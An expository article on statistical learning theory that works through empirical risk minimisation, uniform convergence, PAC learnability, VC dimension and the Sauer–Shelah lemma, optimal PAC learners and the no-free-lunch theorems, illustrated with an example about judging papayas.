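# When can a class of hypotheses be learned? VC dimension, covering numbers and the limits of uniform convergence

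## The setting: samples, errors and guarantees

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when low error on a sample justifies expecting low error on new cases. The question comes up whenever someone forms a rule from past examples and then relies on it, for instance to filter spam or read handwritten digits. The theory began in Moscow in the 1960s with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work on pattern recognition, and in the 1980s computer scientists independently arrived at much the same problem. Part of the motive was philosophical. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe the theory as an attempt to find out what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from empirical data.

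The results guarantee that, given a stated set of candidate rules and enough examples, the learner will very probably pick a rule that does almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. Whether such a guarantee exists depends largely on how rich the set is. Much of the theory consists of ways to measure this richness, of which the VC dimension is the best known.

### The formal setting

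*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to judge from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The *domain* is the set of all objects to be judged, here all pairs of a colour and a softness. The *labels* are 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. An unknown probability distribution D over labelled papayas determines how often each combination of colour and softness appears at the market and how likely a papaya with that combination is to be tasty. The newcomer buys and tastes m papayas, which form the *sample*. The theory assumes that they are independent draws from D and that every future papaya will also come from D.

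D is a distribution over labels as well as objects, so two papayas that look and feel the same may taste different. If 60% of the papayas of a certain colour and softness are tasty, every rule is wrong about at least 40% of them, however much data it was based on. Mistakes by the taster have the same effect. The best possible rule predicts the more likely label at each point, but we can't write it down without knowing D.

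A *hypothesis* is a rule h that assigns a label to every object in the domain. Before seeing any data the learner settles on a *hypothesis class* H, the set of rules from which the choice will come. For papayas, H might contain all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, each rectangle standing for the rule "tasty if inside, not tasty if outside". Every hypothesis then has two kinds of error:

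- its *true risk* R(h), the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from D;
- its *empirical risk* Rₘ(h), the fraction of the m papayas in the sample that it mislabels.

The goal is low true risk, but the learner can compute only empirical risk. So the natural policy is to pick a hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical risk. This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

Without some restriction on H, ERM can fail completely. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty, and colour and softness vary so finely that no exact combination recurs. Consider the rule that gives each papaya in the sample its observed label and calls every other papaya not tasty. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM can return it, but its true risk is 1/2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that even an ordinary class can contain this rule, since a polynomial of high enough degree, thresholded at zero, reproduces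 it.

### Choosing after seeing the data

The law of large numbers does not rule out such a gap, because it applies to a hypothesis fixed before any papaya is tasted. Each papaya is then an independent trial on which the hypothesis errs with probability R(h), so the observed frequency of error converges to R(h) as m grows. This holds for every hypothesis in the class taken singly, but it does not carry over to a hypothesis that the learner picked *because* it did well on these same papayas.

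A predictor can make no errors on a sample and still have a high true risk. Suppose 1,000 islanders each guess the taste of ten papayas by tossing a coin. Each islander has a true risk of 1/2 and a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%. Choosing the islander with the fewest errors will therefore probably select someone who got all ten right by luck and whose true risk is still 1/2.

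A probability bound that holds for each rule separately may not hold for the rule an algorithm selects. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount that colleagues of Vapnik and Chervonenkis thought it would. Yakov Khurgin, a Moscow professor, argued this with Chervonenkis in the summer of 1965. Chervonenkis answered that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis is tiny in Moscow as a whole but much higher in a venereal clinic, even though the clinic is in Moscow, and that searching for the best rule is like visiting the clinic. Khurgin objected that the two young researchers were in effect demanding uniform convergence. Chervonenkis agreed, and the condition has kept that name.

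The classical theorem concerns the frequency of one event. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events converge together, on one and the same sample, and noted that this can fail even in very simple examples. In the language of hypotheses, a class H has the *uniform convergence* property if for every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D and every sample at least that large, with probability at least 1 − δ,

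|Rₘ(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H at once.

This property is enough to justify ERM. Write ĥ for the hypothesis that ERM picks and g for the best hypothesis in the class, the one with the lowest true risk. On any sample where the inequality above holds:

R(ĥ) ≤ Rₘ(ĥ) + ε, by uniform convergence applied to ĥ;

Rₘ(ĥ) + ε ≤ Rₘ(g) + ε, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in H;

Rₘ(g) + ε ≤ R(g) + 2ε, by uniform convergence applied to g.

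So ERM comes within 2ε of the best hypothesis in the class. The first line needs a uniform bound because ĥ changes with the data, and only a bound on all of H at once is sure to include it. A bound for one fixed hypothesis would be enough for the third line, since g doesn't depend on the sample.

The first line is also useful on its own. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls it a "what you see is what you get" guarantee. The argument does not guarantee that R(g) is small. If tasty papayas do not form anything like a rectangle, even the best rectangle is a poor rule, and ERM will find one about as poor. But the empirical risk of ĥ will then very probably be high too, which gives the newcomer a reason to try a different class.

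Sterkenburg cautions that the probability 1 − δ in such guarantees applies to the drawing of the sample. Once the newcomer has tasted the papayas and found a rectangle with an empirical risk of 3%, it does not follow that this rectangle has a 95% probability of a true risk near 3%. Moving from the guarantee to a claim about this rectangle takes a further argument, for instance that either the two risks are close or something exceptional has happened. Sterkenburg still accepts that such guarantees justify a method, and most of the field proceeds on that basis.

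### The bound for finite classes

When H contains finitely many hypotheses, uniform convergence always holds, and the proof takes two steps.

The first step replaces the law of large numbers, which promises convergence eventually and gives no figure for any particular m. Hoeffding's inequality does give one. If m independent quantities with the same distribution lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). For a fixed hypothesis, the quantities are its errors on the m examples (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise), their average is Rₘ(h), and the expected value is R(h). Hence

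P(|Rₘ(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2mε²).

The second step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Writing |H| for the number of hypotheses in H and adding up over all of them,

P(some h in H has |Rₘ(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2|H|exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The required m does not depend on the distribution D, so the same m works for every island. According to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart used the proof assistant Rocq to check a proof of this kind in 2019 and applied the result to small neural networks.

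With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 738 examples for a single hypothesis, the same number needed to check one finished rule on fresh papayas. It requires about 2,120 for 1,000 hypotheses and about 3,500 for a million. The number grows slowly because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so each further factor of 1,000 adds about 1,380 examples. Greater precision increases the number faster. With 2,120 examples, ERM comes within 2ε = 0.10 of the best of the 1,000 hypotheses. Reducing that gap to 0.05 means halving ε, which multiplies the sample by four, to about 8,480.

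Learning takes far fewer examples if some hypothesis in the class makes no errors at all. ERM then returns a hypothesis with zero empirical risk, so its true risk can exceed ε only if some hypothesis with true risk above ε labels all m examples correctly. For any one such hypothesis, the probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−εm). By the union bound, the probability for the whole class is at most |H|exp(−εm), so m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε is enough. With 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 199 examples, compared with 8,480 without the assumption. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had this argument in 1963. Gammerman and Vovk describe the appearance of the number of rules in the formula as a real advance, but say it did not impress colleagues, who expected to prove something better for a whole continuum of rules.

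### PAC learnability

The finite-class bound meets a standard that one can set for any class and any learner, ERM or not. A hypothesis class H is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learner and some sample size m(ε, δ) satisfy the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D: given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D, the learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true risk is within ε of the lowest in H. The smallest such m(ε, δ) is the *sample complexity*. "Approximately" refers to ε, which is unavoidable because a finite sample misses fine detail. "Probably" refers to δ, which is needed because the newcomer could always happen to taste only bad papayas on an island where most are good.

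This is the *agnostic* form of the definition, which does not assume that any rule in H is good. The *realisable* form considers only distributions for which some hypothesis in H makes no errors, and it requires the learner's true risk itself to be below ε. The argument for ERM, with uniform convergence applied at ε/2 in place of ε, shows that a class with uniform convergence is PAC learnable in the agnostic sense. Every finite class is therefore PAC learnable, with a sample complexity of at most 2ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², rounded up.

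The definition fixes the sample size before the distribution, so one size has to be enough for every distribution D. Before reaching the island, the newcomer can work out how many papayas to taste. If the quantifiers were reversed, each distribution would only need some sufficient sample size of its own, which might be 500 on one island and five million on the next, and a learner who does not know D would not know when to stop sampling. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) define learning so that bounds on the sample size must not depend on the underlying distribution.

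### What the setting assumes away

The theory can do without assumptions about D because it makes strong assumptions about how the examples arise. One is that they are independent. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this assumption is safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many different writers, but badly violated in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to test. Forty papayas from one tree would be a milder violation. The law of large numbers can still hold when examples are dependent, but *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) explains that no single rate of convergence applies to all the dependent processes that obey it. Without a quantitative limit on the dependence, there is therefore no counterpart to Hoeffding's inequality.

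The setting also assumes that D stays the same. If the newcomer learns in the dry season and shops in the wet one, none of the bounds apply. Researchers disagree about how often the two assumptions hold in practice. Sterkenburg cites Peter Grünwald, who thinks they may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical.

The statistical definition of PAC learnability also ignores computing time. ERM assumes that the learner can find the minimiser, however long the search takes. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), from which the PAC model descends, used a stricter definition that required the learner to finish in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Valiant argued that if good ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn every function that a small circuit can compute. Such a cipher is easy to compute with the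 key, but an outsider who sees its output on many chosen inputs cannot feasibly compute even an approximation to it. The obstacle is purely computational, since there are only finitely many circuits of a given size. The finite-class bound therefore applies to them, and a moderate sample contains enough information.

### Infinite classes

The class of rectangles is infinite, because each of the four edges can lie at any real number. With |H| = ∞, the bound gives no finite sample size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a practical way round this, which is to count only the rectangles a computer can represent. If it stores each edge in 64 bits, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ of them, and the realisable bound at ε = δ = 0.05 gives a sample size of about 3,610. With 32-bit numbers it gives about 1,835. These figures are usable, but the number of papayas one must taste seems unlikely to depend on how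 precisely a computer stores numbers.

Blumer and colleagues give a direct argument that rectangles can be learned in the realisable case. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that encloses all the tasty papayas in the sample. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the region between them. Suppose a strip of probability ε/4 runs along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle. If the sample contains a papaya from every strip, the region between the rectangles has probability at most ε. A sample of (4/ε)ln(4/δ) papayas includes one from every strip with probability at least 1 − δ. At ε = δ = 0.05 that is 351 examples, whatever the distribution and however precisely the edges are specified.

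The union bound is loose here because it adds up failures as if they never overlapped, while two nearly identical rectangles fail on almost exactly the same samples. The rules that memorise a sample also form an infinite class, but ERM fails on it at every sample size, so counting hypotheses cannot distinguish this class from the rectangles. The argument with strips depends on the shape of rectangles and does not extend in any obvious way even to half-planes, where a straight line separates the two labels. Vapnik and Chervonenkis shared their colleagues' confidence that linear rules could be learned, but until the summer of 1966 they could prove guarantees only for finite classes.

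## Half-planes: how the VC dimension yields a guarantee

By July 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted results that extended beyond finite classes. They announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Their idea was to count the different ways the rules in a class can label a finite set of points, rather than the rules themselves. An infinite class may produce relatively few labelings, and a union bound is then possible, as it is for a finite class.

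### Counting labellings

Suppose the newcomer judges papayas by softness alone, and each rule is a *threshold*, which labels a papaya tasty if its softness is at most a and not tasty otherwise. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label m papayas of different softness in only m + 1 ways. This is because the labels depend only on how many of the papayas have softness at most a, which can be any number from 0 to m.

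*Intervals* label a papaya tasty if its softness lies between a and b, so they can pick out any run of consecutive papayas. There are m(m + 1)/2 such runs, one for each choice of first and last member, and one more labelling in which no papaya is tasty.

*Half-planes* use both colour and softness. Each rule consists of a straight line and a choice of which side is tasty. Take m points, no three of them on one line. Draw a line through any two of them and turn it very slightly anticlockwise about a spot between the two. The line now separates those two points and splits the set into two non-empty groups. Every such split that a straight line can make arises in this way from exactly one pair, so there are m(m − 1)/2 splits. Either side can be the tasty one, which gives m(m − 1) labellings. Two more labellings, with all the points tasty or none of them tasty, bring the total to m² − m + 2.

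The *growth function* Π(m) of a class is the largest number of labellings that its hypotheses can produce on m points. It can't exceed 2ᵐ, the number of possible labellings.

| Class | Π(m) | Π(10) | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | m + 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Intervals | m(m + 1)/2 + 1 | 56 | 2 |
| Half-planes | m² − m + 2 | 92 | 3 |
| All rules on an infinite domain | 2ᵐ | 1,024 | infinite |

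A class *shatters* a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size. Thresholds shatter a single point but never two, because no threshold labels the softer papaya tasty and the firmer one not tasty. Intervals shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

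The VC dimension of half-planes is 3. One shattered set of three points is enough to show that it is at least 3, and half-planes shatter the corners of any triangle, because a line can cut off any one corner and either side can be the tasty one. Showing that it is less than 4 means ruling out every set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, any half-plane that contains those three contains the whole triangle, so it can't label them tasty and the fourth point not tasty. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. If the ends of one diagonal are labelled tasty and the ends of the other not tasty, the tasty side would have to contain the whole first diagonal and the other side the whole second, which is impossible because the diagonals cross.

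Blumer and colleagues list further cases. Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, and the rectangles of the papaya example have VC dimension 4. A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because shattering d points requires at least 2ᵈ different rules. A class of a million rules therefore has VC dimension at most 19.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

On four points half-planes miss only 2 of the 16 labellings, but on ten points they miss 932 of 1,024. Something similar happens in every class that fails to shatter sets of some size. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* states that if a class has VC dimension d, then for every m

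Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m > d the right-hand side is at most (em/d)ᵈ. A growth function therefore either equals 2ᵐ for every m or stays below a polynomial of degree d from some point on. Nothing in between is possible, such as growth like 2 to the power √m.

The lemma follows from a slightly stronger claim: on any finite set of points, the number of labellings a class produces is at most the number of subsets it shatters, including the empty set. If the VC dimension is d, every shattered subset has at most d points, and the sum in the lemma counts all subsets of that size or smaller.

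van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 4*, proves the claim by induction on the number of points. With one point it is immediate. With more, set one point x aside and look at the labellings that the class produces on the rest. Some of them extend to x in only one way and others in both ways. The number of labellings of the full set is therefore the number of labellings of the rest, plus the number of those that extend in both ways.

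By the induction hypothesis, the number of labellings of the rest is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out x. The labellings that extend in both ways come from the hypotheses that have a partner in the class agreeing with them on the rest and disagreeing at x. The induction hypothesis also applies to this smaller class, so the number of these labellings is at most the number of subsets of the rest that it shatters. Whenever it shatters a subset B, the original class shatters B together with x, because every labelling of B comes with both labels for x. The number of these labellings is therefore at most the number of shattered subsets that contain x, and adding the two bounds proves the claim.

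Half-planes shatter 15 subsets of four points in convex position: the empty set, the four single points, the six pairs and the four triples. They produce 14 labellings of the four points. For thresholds and intervals, the lemma gives the exact number of labellings.

Several mathematicians discovered the lemma. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version whose polynomial has degree d + 1, which for half-planes gives a fourth power instead of a cube. Norbert Sauer published the sharp bound in 1972, and Saharon Shelah published the result the same year in work on logic. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, reports asking Sauer where the problem had come from. Sauer had heard it from Paul Erdős but no longer remembered the context Erdős had given for it. He had also heard that Shelah once asked Micha Perles for a proof and got one, that both men forgot about it, and that Shelah later asked Perles again.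 Bottou suspects, but can't establish, that the Russian announcement of 1968 started the question circulating among mathematicians.

### The ghost sample

A union bound over the labellings of the sample is not enough to prove uniform convergence, because two half-planes can label every papaya in the sample the same way and still have different true risks. True risk depends on the whole distribution, so even for a fixed sample there are infinitely many gaps between empirical and true risk to control.

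Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by replacing the true risk with R′ₘ(h), the empirical risk on a second sample of m examples, which depends on only finitely many points. The second sample exists only in the proof, and later writers call it the *ghost sample*. The argument has three steps.

**Comparing with the ghost sample.** Suppose the real sample is misleading, so that some hypothesis has an empirical risk more than ε away from its true risk. Pick one such hypothesis h. The ghost sample is independent of the real one, so from its point of view h is a rule fixed in advance, and the difficulty about choosing after seeing the data disappears. By Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder relative of Hoeffding's, the ghost risk R′ₘ(h) lies within ε/2 of the true risk with probability at least 1/2, provided m ≥ 2/ε². Whenever it does, the two empirical risks of h differ by at least ε/2. Therefore

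P(some h has |Rₘ(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2·P(some h has |Rₘ(h) − R′ₘ(h)| ≥ ε/2).

**Swapping at random.** All 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so we can treat them as drawn together and then split at random into two halves, one of which is the real sample. If a hypothesis errs on 6 of 20 papayas, the probability that a random split puts none of the six in the real sample is about 0.5%. For any fixed 2m examples and any one hypothesis, the probability that its error rates on the two halves differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2exp(−mε²/8). This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers draws without replacement. The two rates can differ by ε/2 or more only if the rate on the real sample is at least ε/4 away from the rate on all 2m examples, which gives the exponent 2m(ε/4)² = mε²/8.

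**Taking the union bound.** If two hypotheses label all 2m objects alike, they make the same errors, and every deal treats them identically. Only the different labellings of 2m points matter, and there are at most Π(2m) of them. The union bound multiplies the probability for one labelling by this number, and the comparison with the ghost sample contributes the further factor of 2:

P(some h in H has |Rₘ(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 4·Π(2m)·exp(−mε²/8).

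This bound resembles the one for finite classes, with Π(2m) in place of |H| and a weaker exponent. It does not depend on the distribution. If Π grows polynomially, the exponential factor shrinks faster than Π(2m) grows, so the class has uniform convergence. If Π(2m) = 4ᵐ, the right-hand side is above 1 for every m and the bound is vacuous. For thresholds, the result includes a classical theorem of Valery Glivenko, which states that the observed distribution of a single quantity approaches its true distribution at all values at once.

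Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all orderings of the 2m examples. Modern proofs usually use a coin toss for each i instead, exchanging the i-th real and ghost examples if the coin lands heads. Krapp and Wirth (2024) give a careful proof of this kind in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*.

### How many examples half-planes need

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample is large enough once 4·Π(2m)·exp(−m/800) ≤ 0.05. The Sauer–Shelah bound (2em/3)³ for Π(2m) gives a sample size of about 29,650. The fourth-power bound of 1971 gives about 39,600, and the exact count of labellings gives about 20,500. All three sample sizes give the same fairly loose guarantee that, with probability at least 0.95, ERM's error is within 2ε = 0.2 of the best half-plane's.

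The true requirement is much smaller. Van Erven gives the optimal order for uniform convergence as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², meaning that the required sample size lies between two constant multiples of this expression. For half-planes at these settings, the expression equals about 600. The constants are unspecified, so 600 is not itself a guarantee, but it suggests that 30,000 is too large by a factor of ten or more.

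Part of the excess comes from the term ln Π(2m) in the classical bound, which grows like d ln m, while the optimal order has only d. A more involved argument called *chaining* removes the logarithm by grouping hypotheses that nearly agree instead of treating them as separate risks. For half-planes, however, the weak exponent contributes more to the excess. With Hoeffding's 2mε² instead of mε²/8, the exact count would give about 980 examples instead of 20,500. The proof loses this factor of 16 in the exponent by halving ε twice, once in the comparison with the ghost sample and once in the random deal.

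The last step of a proof can affect the sample size even more. Krapp and Wirth bound the *average* size of the largest gap, then use Markov's inequality to turn this into a probability. As a result, their sample size grows with 1/δ² rather than with ln(1/δ), as in the older bound, and for half-planes it is about six million. Their aim was to show that a finite sample size exists for every ε and δ, so it didn't matter how large it was.

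### The fundamental theorem

For classification with two labels, the VC dimension settles learnability completely. By the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*, the following are equivalent for any hypothesis class H:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- Every ERM learner succeeds for H in the agnostic setting.
- Some learner succeeds for H in the agnostic setting.
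- Every ERM learner succeeds for H in the realisable setting.
- Some learner succeeds for H in the realisable setting.

Most of the proof is already in place. The ghost-sample argument proves that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, and the 2ε argument proves that uniform convergence implies the success of ERM in the agnostic setting. The realisable statements follow as special cases. The remaining claim, that no learner can succeed if the VC dimension is infinite, follows from the no-free-lunch theorem.

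A two-label class that is learnable in the realisable setting also has uniform convergence, even though realisable learning assumes that a perfect rule exists and lets the learner use any method. Therefore, no method can learn a two-label class on which ERM fails, and a class that is learnable from clean labels is also learnable from noisy ones.

The settings do differ in how many examples they need. Up to constant factors that are the same for all classes, and for small ε and δ, van Erven gives these rates:

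- for uniform convergence and for agnostic learning, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε²;
- for realisable learning, at least (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and at most (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Blumer and colleagues, who proved in 1989 that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, also gave an explicit figure for the realisable setting. Any learner that returns a hypothesis without errors on the sample succeeds with

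m = max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For half-planes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 1,686. The price of a formula that covers every class shows up with rectangles at ε = δ = 0.05. There the formula requires 5,135 examples, while the argument with four strips needed only 351.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's 1984 paper set different rules from the definition of PAC learning that accounts of the theorem usually credit to him. Valiant's learner receives only positive examples, may ask whether any object of its choice is positive, and must never call a negative object positive. Half-planes are learnable under these rules only if the learner can ask such questions. Some classes of VC dimension 1 are not learnable even with the questions. The equivalence therefore holds for the later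 definition, in which the learner sees both labels and may err in both directions.

The step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence also needs a technical condition. The event that *some* hypothesis has a large gap is a union of uncountably many events, and such a union may have no defined probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that the largest gap is measurable, which means that the relevant probabilities exist. Krapp and Wirth showed that the agnostic proof needs measurability of both the largest gap between empirical and true risk and the largest gap between the real sample and the ghost sample.

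Ordinary classes pass this test. H passes if it contains a countable collection of rules from which a sequence can approach any rule in H, meaning that for each object, the sequence's labels eventually match that rule's label and stay matched. For half-planes, those bounded by lines with rational coefficients form such a collection. Krapp and Wirth also construct a class of VC dimension 1 that fails the test, starting from a non-measurable set of real numbers. The distribution in their example puts all its weight on a single point, and the class is still learnable under it because the test is unnecessary for discrete distributions. The converse, that learnability implies finite VC dimension, requires only that each hypothesis is measurable.

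### Where ERM falls short

In the agnostic setting, ERM needs a sample of the optimal order. In the realisable setting, the upper bound for ERM and the lower bound for every learner differ by a factor of ln(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht et al. proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, while the upper bound for ERM has d ln(1/ε) in place of d.

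A small example shows that ERM can need a sample larger by this logarithmic factor. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of papaya and none is tasty. The class contains the rule "nothing is tasty" and, for each type, the rule "only this type is tasty". Its VC dimension is 1, since no rule calls two types tasty. A rule that names a type absent from the sample makes no errors on the sample, so ERM may return it, and its true risk is 1%. To exclude all such rules, the newcomer has to see every type, which takes about 519 papayas on average. With N types it takes roughly N ln N papayas, and since the true risk of such a rule is 1/N, the ln N is the extra logarithmic factor.

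A version of ERM that happened to return "nothing is tasty" would avoid the problem here. But *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) cites a result that for certain other classes and distributions, the extra factor is unavoidable for every *proper* learner, one that always returns a member of the class. To do better in those cases, a learner must be able to return a rule outside H, even though the perfect rule is in H. A majority vote among members of H can be such a rule. For example, a majority vote of three half-planes can produce a region with corners, which no single half-plane has.

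Voting helps because hypotheses trained on different data rarely make the same mistake. Suppose we divide 300 papayas into three blocks of 100 and run on each block a version of ERM that picks a type missing from that block at random and mislabels it. The majority vote is wrong only if at least two of the three hypotheses mislabel the same type, which happens with probability at most 3%. Run on all 300 papayas, the same version of ERM returns a wrong rule more than 99% of the time, because some type is almost certain to be missing.

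Hans Simon turned this idea into a general argument in 2015. Let h be a hypothesis trained without a certain block of data, and let g be one that fits the block perfectly. Either h has low true risk, or the block contains many examples on which h errs. In the second case, g labels all those examples correctly, so the usual bound for ERM, applied only to the region where h errs, shows that g is seldom wrong there. Either way, h and g are rarely wrong together. Simon trained the voters on separate blocks, which reduced the logarithm to a function that grows extremely slowly.

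Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it, closing a gap that had stood for decades. Hanneke's learner builds overlapping subsamples recursively, so each voter trains on much more of the data while every large group of voters still leaves some of it out. The number of subsamples grows like m^0.79, so 4,096 examples give 729 subsamples. Larsen then proved that *bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and practitioners had long used, also reaches the optimal rate. In bagging, each voter trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. About 18·ln(2m/δ) voters are enough, or 217 for 4,096 examples at δ = 0.05. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, constructed another optimal learner with a different trade-off in the computing time spent on ERM.

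*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) showed that a vote among only three ERM hypotheses has the optimal *average* error, which a single ERM hypothesis provably cannot reach in general. It also conjectured that the vote is optimal with high probability. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved this for three hypotheses trained on separate thirds of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the vote is at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/m.

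"Optimal" here describes how the required sample size grows, and the bound can still be very large because its constant is ten million. For half-planes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy requires about 600 million examples, while the 1989 bound guarantees the same accuracy for any single ERM hypothesis with 1,686. The newer bound is smaller only when ε has some 750,000 zeros after the decimal point. The large constant probably comes from the proof more than from the method. Voting may well do better than plain ERM at ordinary sample sizes, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

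### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. The two are equal for thresholds, intervals and half-planes, which have one, two and three parameters respectively. They differ for the class of rules h_α, which has a single parameter, the real number α. The rule h_α labels x as 1 if sin(αx) > 0 and as 0 otherwise.

This class shatters the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵐ for every m. For a given labelling, let α be π times a binary fraction with m + 1 digits. For j from 1 to m, the j-th digit is 0 if the j-th point should get label 1, and 1 if it should get label 0. The final digit is 1. Multiplying α by 2ʲ moves the binary point j places to the right, so α·2ʲ equals π times a whole number whose last binary digit is the j-th digit of the fraction, plus a remainder strictly between 0 and π. The sine is positive if that whole number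 is even and negative if it is odd, so the j-th point gets the required label.

For example, the digits 0, 1, 0 and a final 1 give 2, 4 and 8 the labels 1, 0 and 1. The binary fraction 0.0101 is 5/16, so α = 5π/16. The angles 2α, 4α and 8α are then 0.625π, 1.25π and 2.5π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. The single parameter α can encode any number of labels because a real number has unlimited digits.

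The class does not shatter every set of points. For example, no α gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first two labels require α to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and the third requires it to be at least π/3. In that range sin(4α) is negative, so the fourth point gets the label 0. But the VC dimension depends only on whether *some* set of each size is shattered. This is the right criterion for a guarantee that must hold for every distribution, since the distribution may put all its weight on a shattered set.

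A class can also have many parameters and a small VC dimension. The rule "x is at most a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀" has a thousand parameters, but it is still a threshold, so the class has VC dimension 1. For the sine rules, the precision of α matters. If a computer stores α in 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ rules, so the VC dimension is at most 64. If α can be any real number, no sample size is enough for all distributions, even when one of the sine rules makes no errors.

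## All possible labellings: the no-free-lunch theorems

No learner can succeed with the sine rules because on some sets of points they can produce any labelling. The class of *all* labellings of a domain can do this on every set of points, and a learner who chooses it rules nothing out in advance. If the newcomer describes each papaya by 40 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁴⁰ types of papaya, about a trillion, and the class contains every way of labelling the types tasty or not tasty.

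Because this class is finite, it is PAC learnable in principle, but the realisable bound at ε = δ = 0.05 is about 15 trillion papayas. No learner can guarantee that accuracy and confidence with fewer than 550 billion, half the number of types. This lower limit follows from a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a name that two different results share. The worst-case theorem shows that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. The averaging theorem shows that all learners do equally well on unseen objects when their performance is averaged over all labellings with equal weight. The proofs share a step, but the theorems support different conclusions.

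### The worst-case theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives the standard form of the theorem. For any learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of objects in the domain, there is a distribution D on which some labelling f makes no errors but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, returns a hypothesis with true risk at least 1/8.

To prove it, choose 2m objects, let D be uniform over them, and consider all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. Fix which objects the sample contains, and let x be one that it does not contain. Pair each labelling with the one that differs from it only at x. The learner sees the same labelled sample under both, so it returns the same hypothesis, which is right at x for one labelling and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs at x half the time.

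A sample of m draws misses at least m of the 2m objects, and these carry at least half the probability. The average true risk is therefore at least 1/4. An average can't exceed its largest term, so for at least one labelling f the learner's expected true risk is at least 1/4.

To turn this expected value into a probability, let p be the probability that the true risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1, and with probability 1 − p it is below 1/8, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected value is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) checked the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

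The bound of 1/4 on the expected risk is loose, because some draws repeat. A large sample therefore misses about 61% of the 2m objects, and the average risk is nearer 0.30. The bound also rises with the size of the domain, reaching 1/2 − 1/(2k) if there are at least km objects. A learner that sees at most one object in a hundred can thus face an expected risk of 0.495, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

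The same task can be easier for another learner solely because it has a list of candidate labellings that includes f. If the list contains 1,000 labellings and the learner runs ERM on it, then with 71 examples the probability that its true risk exceeds 1/8 is below 1/7.

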